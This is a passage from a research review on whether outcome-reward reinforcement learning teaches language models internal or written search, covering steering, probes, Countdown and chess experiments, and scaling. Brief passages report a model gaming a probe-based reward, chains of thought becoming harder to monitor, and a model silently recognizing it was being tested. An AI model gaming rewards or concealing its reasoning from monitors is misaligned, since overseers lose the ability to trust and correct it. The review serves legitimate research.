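A model that searches must also backtrack, which means trying something else when a check fails. *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) found directions that control backtracking in the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1's answers. Steering a model by adding such a direction to its activations increases backtracking, and subtracting the direction reduces it.

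In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of direction in a model that had not learned to backtrack. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B to write 300 answers, then ran that model and its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, over the text. For each model, they averaged the activations 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack, usually at the beginning of the previous sentence, and subtracted the overall average. The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

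Either direction made the distilled model write "wait" and "hmm" more often, and the one from the base model worked about as well as the other. Neither had this effect on the base model. The direction seems to represent something more abstract than the word "wait", perhaps a state that often precedes a change of mind, because it did not work by directly raising that word's probability. Ward and colleagues conclude that training connected an existing representation to a new behaviour.

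They describe the result as an existence proof, and it has considerable limits. The direction was active in many places where no backtracking followed, and some backtracking occurred without it. Random noise also noticeably increased the use of "wait". The study covers one model, which learned from a teacher's answers rather than from outcome reward.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, compared the two kinds of training. They sorted the sentences in each trained model's answers into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result. To do this, they used a small network that describes activations as combinations of a few features. For each category, they found a vector that pushed the base model towards writing that kind of sentence.

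Finally, the researchers had the base model generate answers while the trained model ran alongside it. Wherever the two models predicted different next tokens, they used the trained model's activations to select a category and added that category's vector to the base model's activations. The table shows the results on MATH-500 for four models trained with outcome reward.

| Base model | Base alone | Base with steering | RL-trained model | Share of the gap recovered |
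|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |

Steering affected only about 5–12% of tokens but recovered an average of 76% of the gap for these models across three mathematics benchmarks. For models that had imitated a teacher, the paper reports an average of 11%, but that figure appears to include one model trained by both methods. Without that model, the average is about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that outcome reward mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while imitation teaches it new ones.

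Their controls show that the choice of vector matters. In two of the pairs, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. Choosing categories at random cut this to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the base model perform worse than it did without steering.

Both studies used Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled version, and their results are consistent. Ward and colleagues could not make the base model backtrack by steering it, and Venhoff and colleagues recovered essentially none of the gap between the two models. The base model represented something relevant to backtracking, but that representation was not connected to the behaviour. The RL-trained Qwen models may have needed to learn fewer new mechanisms because their base models could already backtrack.

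Even so, the success of steering does not mean that pretraining supplied the whole search procedure, because the trained model still chose where to intervene and which skill to use. Such choices make up much of a search procedure. A solver that checks, drops and replaces candidates at random moments is hardly searching. If outcome reward teaches a model when to do these things, it may have created learned search out of existing skills.

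### Signals that can be read but not used for steering

A good search also requires some sense of whether the current path can still succeed. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) looked for such a sense in a model with 3 million weights, trained from scratch on ChainSearch, their version of Countdown. Each puzzle has six numbers and a target between 100 and 999, and a special marker in the text shows where the solver returns to an earlier state. The study used no reinforcement learning. The model learned from written searches, first from 6.9 million random explorations and then from about 800,000 searches by a program. It solved 71% of test puzzles.

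The researchers trained probes to predict whether the solver could still reach the target without backtracking and whether its final answer would be correct. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 by chance. For final-answer correctness, the score was well above chance early in the text and rose to about 0.94 by the end.

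The first question is hard to judge by eye, and the paper's own example gets it wrong. The numbers are 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, and the target is 425. According to the paper, the move 6 × 75 = 450 leads to a dead end. In fact, the remaining numbers still reach the target:

450 − 50 / (3 − 10 / 10) = 450 − 25 = 425

If the probes' labels contain similar errors, the results on the first question are less reliable. The results on final answers do not depend on these labels.

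Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model towards correctness, using directions from the probes, from differences between average activations, and from direct optimization for correct answers. None helped consistently. In the comparison that varied the number of attention heads, the best result corrected five of 256 answers but made three or four others wrong. Steering at several points in the text mainly made more answers worse. Steering did have some effect, since it changed the length of the text and the amount of backtracking.

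A direction that represents "this is going well" need not encode the next move, so this result does not show that the model doesn't use its representation of progress. Lee and colleagues tested only whether steering changed the verdict, which is a much easier effect to produce. A more direct test of search would steer the ChainSearch model towards "dead end" and count how often it immediately backtracks.

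A student project found the same pattern after reinforcement learning. Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026), in *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, took a Qwen2.5-0.5B model that had already learned from Countdown examples and trained it with outcome reward for 100 steps. The AUROC of a correctness probe at the end of the reasoning rose from about 0.91 to 0.98. Steering along the probe's direction did no better than steering in a random direction, but using the probe to choose one of 16 answers raised accuracy from 54.9% to 67.0%.

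The project also tested whether the model internally retained correct answers after abandoning them in writing. In 490 outputs, it wrote a correct equation and later replaced it with a wrong one. The probe's average estimate that the answer was correct fell from 0.86 to 0.15, close to the 0.09 for outputs that were wrong throughout. The model's internal assessment apparently changed along with the text.

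When Yeung and Ramaswamy used the probe's score as the reward, accuracy dropped by 22 to 25 percentage points because the model learned to produce text that the probe scored highly. Afterwards, steering along the same direction had a small effect on accuracy. A probe can therefore stop being a reliable measure of correctness once training optimizes for its score.

### Cutting the reasoning short

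If a model settles on its answer before it writes, cutting its reasoning short should not change the answer. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned this idea into a score. They cut each chain of thought after k tokens, forced the model to answer, and recorded the probability p_k of the answer it had given after its full reasoning of T tokens. They then averaged over every cutting point:

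causal importance = average over k of JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is 0 if they are equal and at most 1 if measured in bits.

Suppose a Countdown answer has five lines of equal length. If the probability of the final answer is 0.05 until the fifth line and 1 from then on, the score is about 0.68. If it is 0.9 at the start and reaches 1 on the fifth line, the score is about 0.04, because the text hardly affected the answer.

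A second score, sufficiency, measures whether the reasoning makes sense on its own. The researchers removed the final answer from the text and asked GPT-4o-mini to work it out, once with the original question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if both attempts give the same answer.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with outcome reward on each of 40 tasks from the ReasoningGym collection. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. Sufficiency fell on 17. Both scores rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. Causal importance rose on Countdown, among other tasks.

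They also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended below 0.15, these models did as well as or slightly better than the ones that wrote their reasoning, so the written reasoning seems to have been unnecessary there. On tasks where at least one score was high, the models that reasoned in writing scored about 18 points higher.

The study proposes two remedies. The first is to prime the model before reinforcement learning by training it on worked reasoning from OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. The researchers tried this on eight tasks with scores near zero, including small Sudoku puzzles and matrix rotation. Priming with 64 examples raised causal importance after reinforcement learning from about 0.05 to 0.4 and sufficiency from below 0.1 to about 0.65. Accuracy rose from about 30% to at least 50% with the larger sets of examples. The second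 remedy is to add one of the scores to the reward. This made the reasoning easier to follow and increased its causal importance at about the same accuracy, but it did not reliably help on tasks where the model almost never succeeded at first.

A model rewarded directly for causal importance could earn the extra reward by learning to answer badly whenever its reasoning is cut short. Sufficiency rose alongside causal importance, which is some evidence against this.

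A high score on Countdown is also weaker evidence of search than it seems. The solution usually appears on the last line, so cutting the text off before that line removes the solution, and the score would be high even if the earlier failed candidates had no influence on the final one. Researchers could test for that influence by replacing the failed candidates with others of the same length, or with candidates for a different puzzle, and checking whether the model still finds the solution as often.

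### When checks and candidates disappear from the text

Outcome reward gives no credit for written verdicts on candidate answers, and models sometimes stop writing them. In the experiment that compared Qwen with Llama, Gandhi and colleagues noticed that Qwen at first wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Late in training, it listed candidates without comment and stopped when it reached the target.

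This is still written search, because the candidates are in the text and the model responds to their results. The evaluation has probably moved into the activations. The mechanism that Lee and colleagues found would be enough for this, because its heads compare a result with the target before the model writes a verdict. Gandhi and colleagues did not examine Qwen's activations, so this explanation is untested. If it is correct, a count of words such as "check" or "too high" can fall while the model checks as much as before.

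The candidates can also disappear from the written reasoning. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown with outcome reward and found that some saved versions gave only the final equation. When prompted to verbalize its thinking, one of these versions solved 59% of 100 puzzles, compared with 98% for a version that had kept its written reasoning. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to look for logical flaws, and it found 169 in the first version's texts and 2 in the second's.

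Gai and colleagues also cut each text at eleven evenly spaced points, asked the model for an answer at each one, and recorded how often it was correct. They call the model prematurely confident on a text if this share does not rise steadily through it. The model was prematurely confident on 55% of the forced texts and 24% of the normal ones. They infer that the forced reasoning had little connection with how the model reached its answer.

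The comparison omits the silent model's accuracy when it answers in its usual way, which is the most important figure for studying internal search. If the model solved 98% of puzzles silently, its activations would be a good place to look for search. If it solved far fewer, it may have lost a useful skill. Park and colleagues saw this loss in small Countdown models that stopped reasoning in writing and earned only the reward for format.

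To prevent premature confidence, Gai and colleagues changed the reward. At six points in each text, from 0% to 100% of its length, they sampled ten answers and calculated the share that were correct, c₀ to c₁₀₀. They then subtracted a penalty from the attempt's advantage in GRPO, proportional to

0.5c₀ + 0.3c₂₀ + 0.1c₄₀ − 0.1c₆₀ − 0.3c₈₀ − 0.5c₁₀₀

If the model answers correctly from the start, every share is 1 and the terms cancel to zero. If it starts answering correctly just before the 60% mark and continues to do so, the result is −0.9, which counts as a bonus. The formula therefore rewards progress during the text more than it penalizes early confidence. It also gives credit to a text that reaches the right answer and then moves away from it.

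On difficult four-number puzzles, this method reached 61.1% accuracy and ordinary GRPO reached 19.1%. On easier ones, they reached 81.4% and 79.2%. Some of the gain on the difficult puzzles came from the partial credit for wrong answers, but applying the new term only to correct answers still added 24 points. The GRPO baseline may also be low because its training run went badly. The resulting model's pass@128 was only 24.0%, barely above its single-attempt accuracy, so it gave almost the same answers every time. Park and colleagues got a smaller Qwen model to 82% on their own four-number puzzles with ordinary GRPO, although some of their runs failed.

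Gai and colleagues attribute the result to how often the model reasons step by step at the start of training. Harder puzzles make written reasoning more useful, up to a point, but they also make successful reasoning rarer, so outcome reward has little to reinforce. This may be why Countdown is a success in one study and a failure in the other. The same reward can strengthen written search or eliminate it, depending on how hard the puzzles are and what the model tends to write at first.

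### What would distinguish internal search from a shortcut

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) came closest to recording internal search, but in a different kind of model. They studied Huginn, a pretrained model with 3.5 billion weights that passes its activations through the same four layers repeatedly before it writes a token. This design lets researchers read the answer the model would give after each pass.

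They gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions, each with 25 different orders of the four options, and recorded 30 passes. When asked how starfish are classified, the model first spread its probability over the options, then favoured "fish", then switched to the correct answer, "echinoderm". It made at least one such switch in 32% of cases, and its accuracy was 34% higher in those cases than in the rest. The option it switched away from was the wrong answer closest in meaning to the question 72% of the time, compared with about a third by chance. The model took 54% more passes to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were unrelated to the question.

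A simpler process than search could also produce these recordings. The model might add up evidence for all four options at once, with superficial evidence arriving first. The leading option would then change without the model testing and rejecting a candidate. Only 52% of the switches ended at the correct answer. The question also supplied the candidates, so the model did not have to generate any. Cui and Ye changed the options but not the activations, and telling the two processes apart would require an experiment on the activations.

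Tic-tac-toe shows what a shortcut might look like. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation* (Nagar and Tan, 2026) used GRPO to train three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights to choose the best move. The trained models chose it 27–76% of the time, compared with at most 8% for the untrained models in the same format. In the best model, training made the stage of the game, which the prompt already gives, much more prominent in the activations of a middle layer. Strategic situations, such as a threat that the player must block, became only slightly more prominent, and symmetry between boards remained weakly represented.

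A model can use information that takes up little of its activations, so weak prominence does not prove that the information is absent. The behavioural results are more informative. Accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt showed the board as a text drawing instead of describing it in words. When the researchers rotated or reflected a board, the model chose the corresponding move only about 57% of the time. A player that looked ahead would find equally good moves on both boards, although it might choose differently among tied best moves.

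For Countdown, evidence of internal search would have to come from a model that answers without writing out candidates. Given 20, 14 and 40 and a target of 28, researchers would look inside the model for intermediate results that the answer does not use, such as 54 from 40 + 14, and for a signal that these cannot lead to the target. They would then alter that signal. If marking 560 / 20 as a failure made the model switch to a different candidate, and marking 54 as promising made it continue from 54, the model would be using comparisons between candidates to choose its output.

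A model using a shortcut would instead rely on convenient relations, such as the matching ratios in this puzzle (40 to 20 and 28 to 14), and would fail on puzzles of the same size that lack them. Disabling the parts that compare results with the target would make little difference to its answers. Researchers would need both kinds of test, because a model could also use a shortcut on easy puzzles and search only when the shortcut fails.

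## Sweeps over model size and compute, and evidence from large training runs

Most of the experiments described so far used one or two model sizes and a single training budget, so they cannot show how results change with scale. Researchers study this with sweeps, repeating the same training at many sizes and budgets. Shen and colleagues wanted to vary both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would cost too much with full-sized language models, so they used small models that read and write only chess moves.

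### Chess models trained in three stages

The models share the architecture of Alibaba's Qwen3 language models but have a vocabulary of only 81 tokens. Each move takes four tokens: the piece, its starting square, its destination square and any special feature, such as check. In pretraining, models of ten sizes, from 5 million to 1 billion weights, learned to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess.

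The second stage taught written search by example. For each of 33,000 puzzles, a pretrained model with 200 million weights sampled possible continuations. The researchers merged continuations that began with the same moves into a tree and wrote it out branch by branch. They then added the continuation that the chess program Stockfish rated best.

In one printed example, White can checkmate immediately by capturing on f7 with the queen. The model's text begins with several lines in which White retreats a knight. It also includes castling and the queen's capture, and the model then plays the capture. The text contains only moves, without verdicts like the "not 28" in the Countdown example, so any judgment of the lines happens in the activations.

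The last stage was GRPO on about 62,000 puzzles, with eight attempts at each. An attempt received a reward of 1 if every move matched the puzzle's only solution, and 0 otherwise. The researchers ran this stage 36 times, starting from models with 20, 50, 200 and 680 million weights and different amounts of pretraining.

All 36 runs started from models that had already learned to write out a search, so the sweep can show how outcome reward changes this behavior but not whether outcome reward can create it.

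### Predicting the result from pretraining

Over the range of compute in the study, accuracy after reinforcement learning roughly followed a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

accuracy = R + B × log₁₀(C / C₀)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning and C₀ is a fixed reference amount. R is the accuracy at C₀, and B is the gain in accuracy from each tenfold increase in compute. For example, a model with an R of 20% and a B of 5 points would reach 25% with ten times the reference compute and 30% with a hundred times.

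Shen and colleagues could predict both R and B from pretraining. R depended on the pretraining loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts moves in games it has not seen. The rank correlation between lower loss and higher accuracy was 0.93 at the smallest reference amount and 0.99 at a much larger one. Loss predicted accuracy after reinforcement learning better than it predicted accuracy just before it. This fits the tower-puzzle results, where accuracy before reinforcement learning did not predict accuracy afterwards well.

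The gain from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning grew with the number of pretraining tokens. In the fitted formula, ten times as many tokens add a little under 2 points to that gain. Increasing model size has a smaller effect on it. Chess models that were pretrained for longer therefore started higher and improved faster during reinforcement learning.

To test the formula, the researchers left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others, with a typical error of about 2 points. When they left out every run at the largest size, 680 million weights, the error on those runs rose to 4.8 points. Errors could be far larger for frontier models, which are much bigger and train on different data. The straight-line fit also fails when scores approach the limits of a test. On the easiest puzzles, the larger models were already close to the maximum score, so their gains looked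 small.

### Dividing a budget between the two stages

With a fixed budget, more pretraining leaves less compute for reinforcement learning. For the model with 20 million weights, the share of compute used for reinforcement learning in the best runs grew from 5% at small budgets to 32% at large ones.

A simplified calculation shows what this implies. Suppose that, near a given budget, accuracy rises by *a* points for each tenfold increase in pretraining and by *b* points for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning is then

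b / (a + b)

At a share of 5%, *a* is 19 times *b*, and at 32% it is about twice *b*. The best share grew because pretraining had diminishing returns. If both returns had stayed constant, it would not have changed. Early on, a little more pretraining greatly improves the model, and reinforcement learning cannot make up for a weak starting model. Later, more pretraining lowers the loss only slightly.

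The fitted formula gives a similar trend across model sizes, from about 20% at the budget where a model with 50 million weights becomes the best choice to 28% at the budget where one with 680 million does. Predicted accuracy changes little near the best split, so the upward trend is more reliable than the exact percentages.

The best split of compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning also depends on the measure. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat during reinforcement learning in the larger models, and using the same compute for more pretraining often improved it more.

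### Different effects on easy and hard puzzles

Shen and colleagues tried to explain the flat pass@16 by comparing the probability that a model with 50 million weights gave each legal move before and after reinforcement learning. On easy puzzles, the correct move was usually already among the model's top three and became more likely. On hard puzzles, it was more common for a correct move with a probability below 5% to rise into the top three, but also for the correct move to stay outside the top three while the model's favourite wrong move gained probability. Gains on some hard puzzles could therefore offset losses on others.

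They also tested whether reinforcement learning had only exaggerated the model's existing preferences, which would mean raising every probability to the same power and rescaling the results to add up to 1. A power of 2, for example, turns probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% into 78%, 20% and 2%. The best-fitting power, 1.35, accounted for only 17% of the difference between the model's move probabilities before and after training. The changes varied too much from position to position for a single power to describe them.

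This rules out uniform exaggeration but not sharpening in the broader sense. A move with a probability of 4% appears at least once in 16 attempts about half the time, so the model could already produce some of the moves whose probability rose from below 5%.

### Wider search, but not deeper

Because the reasoning consists of moves, the researchers could rebuild the search tree from each answer. They did this throughout two training runs, on models with 20 million and 50 million weights. As training went on, the models considered more alternatives at each position, while the maximum depth of the tree stayed roughly the same. Stockfish gave higher ratings to their candidate moves and to the replies they predicted for the opponent. The models became more likely to consider the correct move and to play the best move they had considered. They also returned to earlier lines more often.

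This is direct evidence that outcome reward can improve a written search, because it covers the candidates and the choice among them as well as the final score. But even after 1,000 steps, few of the larger model's answers followed the solution four moves deep, counting both sides' moves. The examples in the second stage averaged about five moves per line, so the models may have kept to a depth they learned by imitation.

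In one experiment, the researchers took a model from the second stage, replaced the opponent's replies in its reasoning with those from the real solution, and let the model continue. Accuracy rose, so the written lines influenced the final move. But the real replies also reveal something about the solution, and that hint may account for part of the gain.

After the second stage, models that wrote out a search were less accurate on a single attempt than models trained on the answers alone, although the larger ones had a higher pass@16. Shen and colleagues ran reinforcement learning only on the models that wrote out a search, so the sweep cannot show whether writing out a search made reinforcement learning more effective.

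### A check on mathematics

To see whether the pattern holds for text, the group pretrained one language model with about a billion weights on 200 billion mostly mathematical tokens. They saved 14 checkpoints and trained each on worked solutions, then with GRPO on mathematics problems. Checkpoints with lower pretraining loss again reached higher accuracy, and those with more pretraining improved faster.

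All 14 versions came from a single run at one model size, so this check cannot show what a larger model would do. Loss fell as the number of tokens rose, so the check also cannot separate their effects. It measured only answer accuracy. The evidence that outcome reward widens search comes from chess alone.

### Reinforcement learning on larger models

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is an hour of work by one graphics processor. They trained mainly a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics and fitted its accuracy on held-out problems with an S-shaped curve:

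accuracy = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M / C)^s)

R₀ is the starting accuracy, A is the ceiling that accuracy approaches with unlimited compute, M is the compute at which accuracy is halfway from R₀ to A, and s controls how steep the curve is.

Suppose R₀ is 20%, A is 60%, M is 900 GPU-hours and s is 1. Accuracy is then 30% after 300 GPU-hours, 40% after 900, 50% after 2,700 and 56% after 8,100. The first two threefold increases add 10 points each, and the third adds 6. The middle of the curve looks like the straight line from the chess sweep, so it is hard to estimate the ceiling from a short run. Shen and colleagues could estimate ceilings only for their model with 20 million weights.

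Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of their longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, and closely predicted the second half. They also found that the ceiling depends on the training method. For example, using greater numerical precision in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Some methods that led at small amounts of compute fell behind at large amounts.

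That reversal matters for the small priming experiments because Gandhi and colleagues compared their models after 250 steps. A model could be ahead at that point because priming raised its performance ceiling or because priming helped it reach the same ceiling sooner, and only longer runs can distinguish between the two.

Longer training may also reveal abilities that short runs miss. In the 2025 ProRL project, researchers trained a model with 1.5 billion weights on a mixture of reasoning tasks for about 2,000 steps and 16,000 GPU-hours. According to Khatri and colleagues, this produced new solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. We would expect this from the count of successful groups in the key-and-hammer game, because a longer run gives rare successes more chances to occur. But ProRL also used periodic resets and other measures to keep training stable, so length may not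 be the only cause.

### Coverage and strategies in models with 12 to 14 billion weights

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether larger models show the same mixture of gains and losses. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems, with about 1.6 million attempts per model. They also trained a second copy of the Qwen model on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems.

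Reinforcement learning most often raised pass@1 and lowered pass@1024, especially in mathematics. On BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the mathematics training raised Qwen's pass@1 from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. On a set of programming contests, pass@1024 rose in one copy of Qwen and fell in the other, and on the 2025 AIME it moved in opposite directions in Qwen and Gemma. Results from one model trained on one mixture are therefore weak evidence about what reinforcement learning does in general.

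As in the smaller models, a rise in pass@1024 may reflect strategies that the base model already used, but too rarely for the test to detect. Cheng and colleagues study a simplified model that picks a strategy from a fixed list and then carries it out. They prove that changing how often the model picks each strategy is enough to raise or lower pass@k.

To compare strategies, they also took 16 answers from the base Qwen model and 16 from the mathematics-trained copy on each of 240 questions, and had a language model group the answers by method. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

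Sixteen answers are too few to show that a method is new. A method that the base model uses 5% of the time would be missing from all 16 answers 44% of the time. Some cases are more convincing. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster method. Even then, the base model may occasionally use the faster method.

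The team continued both Qwen runs from step 200 to step 350 to test the two scaling formulas. Accuracy in the mathematics run stayed close to the straight line, while accuracy in the mixed run levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicts. Both formulas were less reliable for programming and planning than for mathematics.

### Outcome reward and distillation at 32 billion weights

*DeepSeek-R1* compares reinforcement learning with distillation at an intermediate size, using Qwen2.5-32B as the base model for both. After more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved 47.0% of the 2024 AIME on average. The model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's answers solved 72.6%.

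The 32-billion-weight model could therefore learn methods that it did not discover through its own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 is much larger and was extensively trained, so the comparison does not show that imitation is better when no stronger model exists. It does suggest that when outcome reward fails to produce search in a small model, that model may still be able to carry out the search, and a larger model might discover it.

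### What laboratories disclose

Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 100,000 GPU-hours for reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. They also report that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. Cheng and colleagues report that in Meta's results for its Muse Spark model, published in April 2026, training scores rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps.

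The rising budgets are consistent with the chess sweep, where the best share of compute for reinforcement learning grew with total compute. Outsiders cannot tell whether laboratories increased their budgets for that reason. The figures also cover only compute and scores, whereas a test of learned search would need samples of the models' answers from before and after training.

### How small experiments differ from frontier training

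The starting models differ in how much written reasoning they were trained on. OLMo-3's mid-training data included reasoning transcripts, and frontier models may have been trained on many more. In small models, Gandhi and colleagues varied the amount of backtracking and verification in Llama's mid-training data, and Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues varied how often a timely switch appeared in pretraining data. Both changes strongly affected what the models could learn from outcome reward. Neither experiment has a counterpart at frontier scale, where outsiders do not know what the training data contains.

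Frontier models also train on many kinds of tasks at once. Khatri and colleagues found that accuracy followed a predictable curve whether they trained on mathematics alone or on mathematics and programming. Cheng and colleagues found that adding programming problems could reverse the change in pass@1024. These experiments covered only two subjects and did not measure how often the models tried and rejected candidates. It is still unknown whether a varied mixture favours general search procedures over shortcuts that work for one task.

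The length of attempts has a clearer effect on accuracy. Gandhi and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens for Countdown. Khatri and colleagues compared limits of about 14,000 and 32,000 tokens, and found that the longer limit slowed early progress but raised the estimated accuracy ceiling. Longer answers leave room for more candidates, but also for longer calculations and repetition. Researchers would have to count the candidates in the answers to find out which of these raised the ceiling.

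A model with a tool for running code could solve a four-number Countdown puzzle by writing a program that tries all 1,152 paths. The program would do the searching, and the model would only need to know how to write it. Qian and colleagues trained small models to look up documents, but they did not compare models with and without that tool. Khatri and colleagues leave training with tools and over several turns to future work. None of the experiments described so far isolates the effect of tools on written search.

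Reward quality also differs. A program can check a Countdown answer perfectly, but many useful tasks, such as writing a report, have no exact check. Shao and colleagues replaced correct rewards with random and wrong ones, and Zhang and colleagues added rewards for correct steps. Frontier training is more likely to involve rewards that are usually right but wrong in systematic ways that a model could learn to exploit. An experiment closer to frontier training would gradually increase the share of wrong verdicts on a search task and measure how the search changes.

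Compute differs by several orders of magnitude. The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run cost more than 6,000 times as much as TinyZero, and later frontier runs were larger still. Researchers have varied compute more systematically than the other five differences, using chess models with up to 680 million weights and an 8-billion-weight model trained for up to 100,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues also trained Llama-4 Scout, which uses 17 billion of its weights for each token. Scout exceeded the 8-billion-weight model's accuracy with one sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Only the chess study tracked the structure of the search during training, and it did so only for its two smallest model sizes.

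### What researchers can measure inside frontier models

Written answers may become a poorer record of how frontier models solve problems. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting written candidates could therefore miss any search these models do in their activations. However, Claude's improvement at solving problems silently could also come from better rules of thumb rather than search.

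Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a complete account of the mechanisms inside a network. Lindsey says it now concentrates on work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as monitoring models' activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Smith, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describes a similar change at Google DeepMind in 2025. Neither team now focuses on fully reconstructing a frontier model's mechanisms, which would settle whether the model contains a search algorithm.

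Some of the newer tools could still provide evidence. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) jointly train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model had sometimes recognized that it was being tested without saying so.

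Such a tool, applied to a model that solves Countdown silently, might describe candidates that never appear in the answer. However, its training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their audit findings with independent methods.

Another tool, the Jacobian lens, shows which concepts a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved version in *Circuits Updates* that more reliably reveals the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning. On Countdown, it might reveal intermediate results that the model calculates and then abandons. Anthropic has also described an internal workspace in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output.

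As with small models, researchers would have to alter an abandoned result and see whether the model chooses differently. Outsiders need access to the model's activations to do this, but both research groups have released versions of their tools for open models.

Cammarata is more optimistic about a full account, and in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Part of the evidence comes from an older image-recognition network in which almost no neurons in the last layer had a clear meaning. After ordinary improvements to the network's design, with the same size and training data, at least 99% of them did. If the hypothesis holds for frontier language models, understanding individual neurons would help, but researchers would still have to work out how those neurons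 combine to propose and compare candidates.

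## Designs for a controlled sweep on mid-size models

Existing experiments each change one or two conditions and use different models and puzzles, so their results are hard to combine. A controlled sweep would vary several conditions on the same models and record when learned search appears. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 work, discusses which conditions are likely to matter.

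### Conditions that may favour search

Simple rules are enough for perfect play in tic-tac-toe, so a network trained on it gains nothing from search. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such rules, and the best programs in 2019 combined learned heuristics with a handwritten tree search. Hubinger and colleagues argue that varied tasks favour search because a model that searches can work out an answer to each new problem without having learned all the necessary heuristics in training.

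They illustrate this with a toy calculation. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where each bit halves the number of options left. It can spend f(x) of these bits on teaching the model a search that adds x bits to every problem. It divides the rest among N kinds of problem, so each kind receives

(P − f(x)) / N + x

Suppose that P is 1,000, and that search adds 10 bits to each kind of problem but takes 500 bits to learn. With 10 kinds of problem, each receives 100 bits without search and 50 + 10 = 60 with it. With 1,000 kinds, each receives 1 bit without search and 10.5 with it. The break-even point is 500 / 10 = 50 kinds. The calculation favours search because it assumes that each kind needs a completely different policy, while in practice one heuristic often works for many kinds.

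Hubinger and colleagues also expect a bias towards simple solutions to favour search, because a general method for solving mazes is shorter to describe than a list of every turn in one long maze. Memory should help, because a model that can store intermediate results has more time to finish a search. A penalty on running time should make search less likely.

Gradient descent must also be able to reach the search procedure in small steps. If a partial procedure doesn't improve performance, training may never find the complete one. The effect of model capacity is ambiguous, because small models have more need to compress what they learn, but large models can represent more procedures.

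### Whether gradient descent favours internal search

The Alignment Forum post *inner search processes are not compute efficient* disputes the argument from simplicity. The shortest program for a task is often very inefficient to run. Bogosort, for example, shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Human programmers like short programs because they save programmers' time. But gradient descent adjusts a network that does a fixed amount of computation, so any computation the network uses to compare candidates is unavailable for better heuristics.

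The post makes an exception for tasks with few regularities, such as randomized mazes, where no shortcut works as well as search. Its argument also covers only processes that compare candidates, so a network could still steer towards a goal without comparing candidates, as a thermostat does. A later note in the post cites a reply in which John Wentworth argues that some heuristics are general enough to make search worthwhile across many problems.

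The objection is weaker for written search, because its amount of computation is not fixed. A pure outcome reward does not penalize extra tokens below the length limit, so experimenters can make search easier or harder by raising or lowering that limit.

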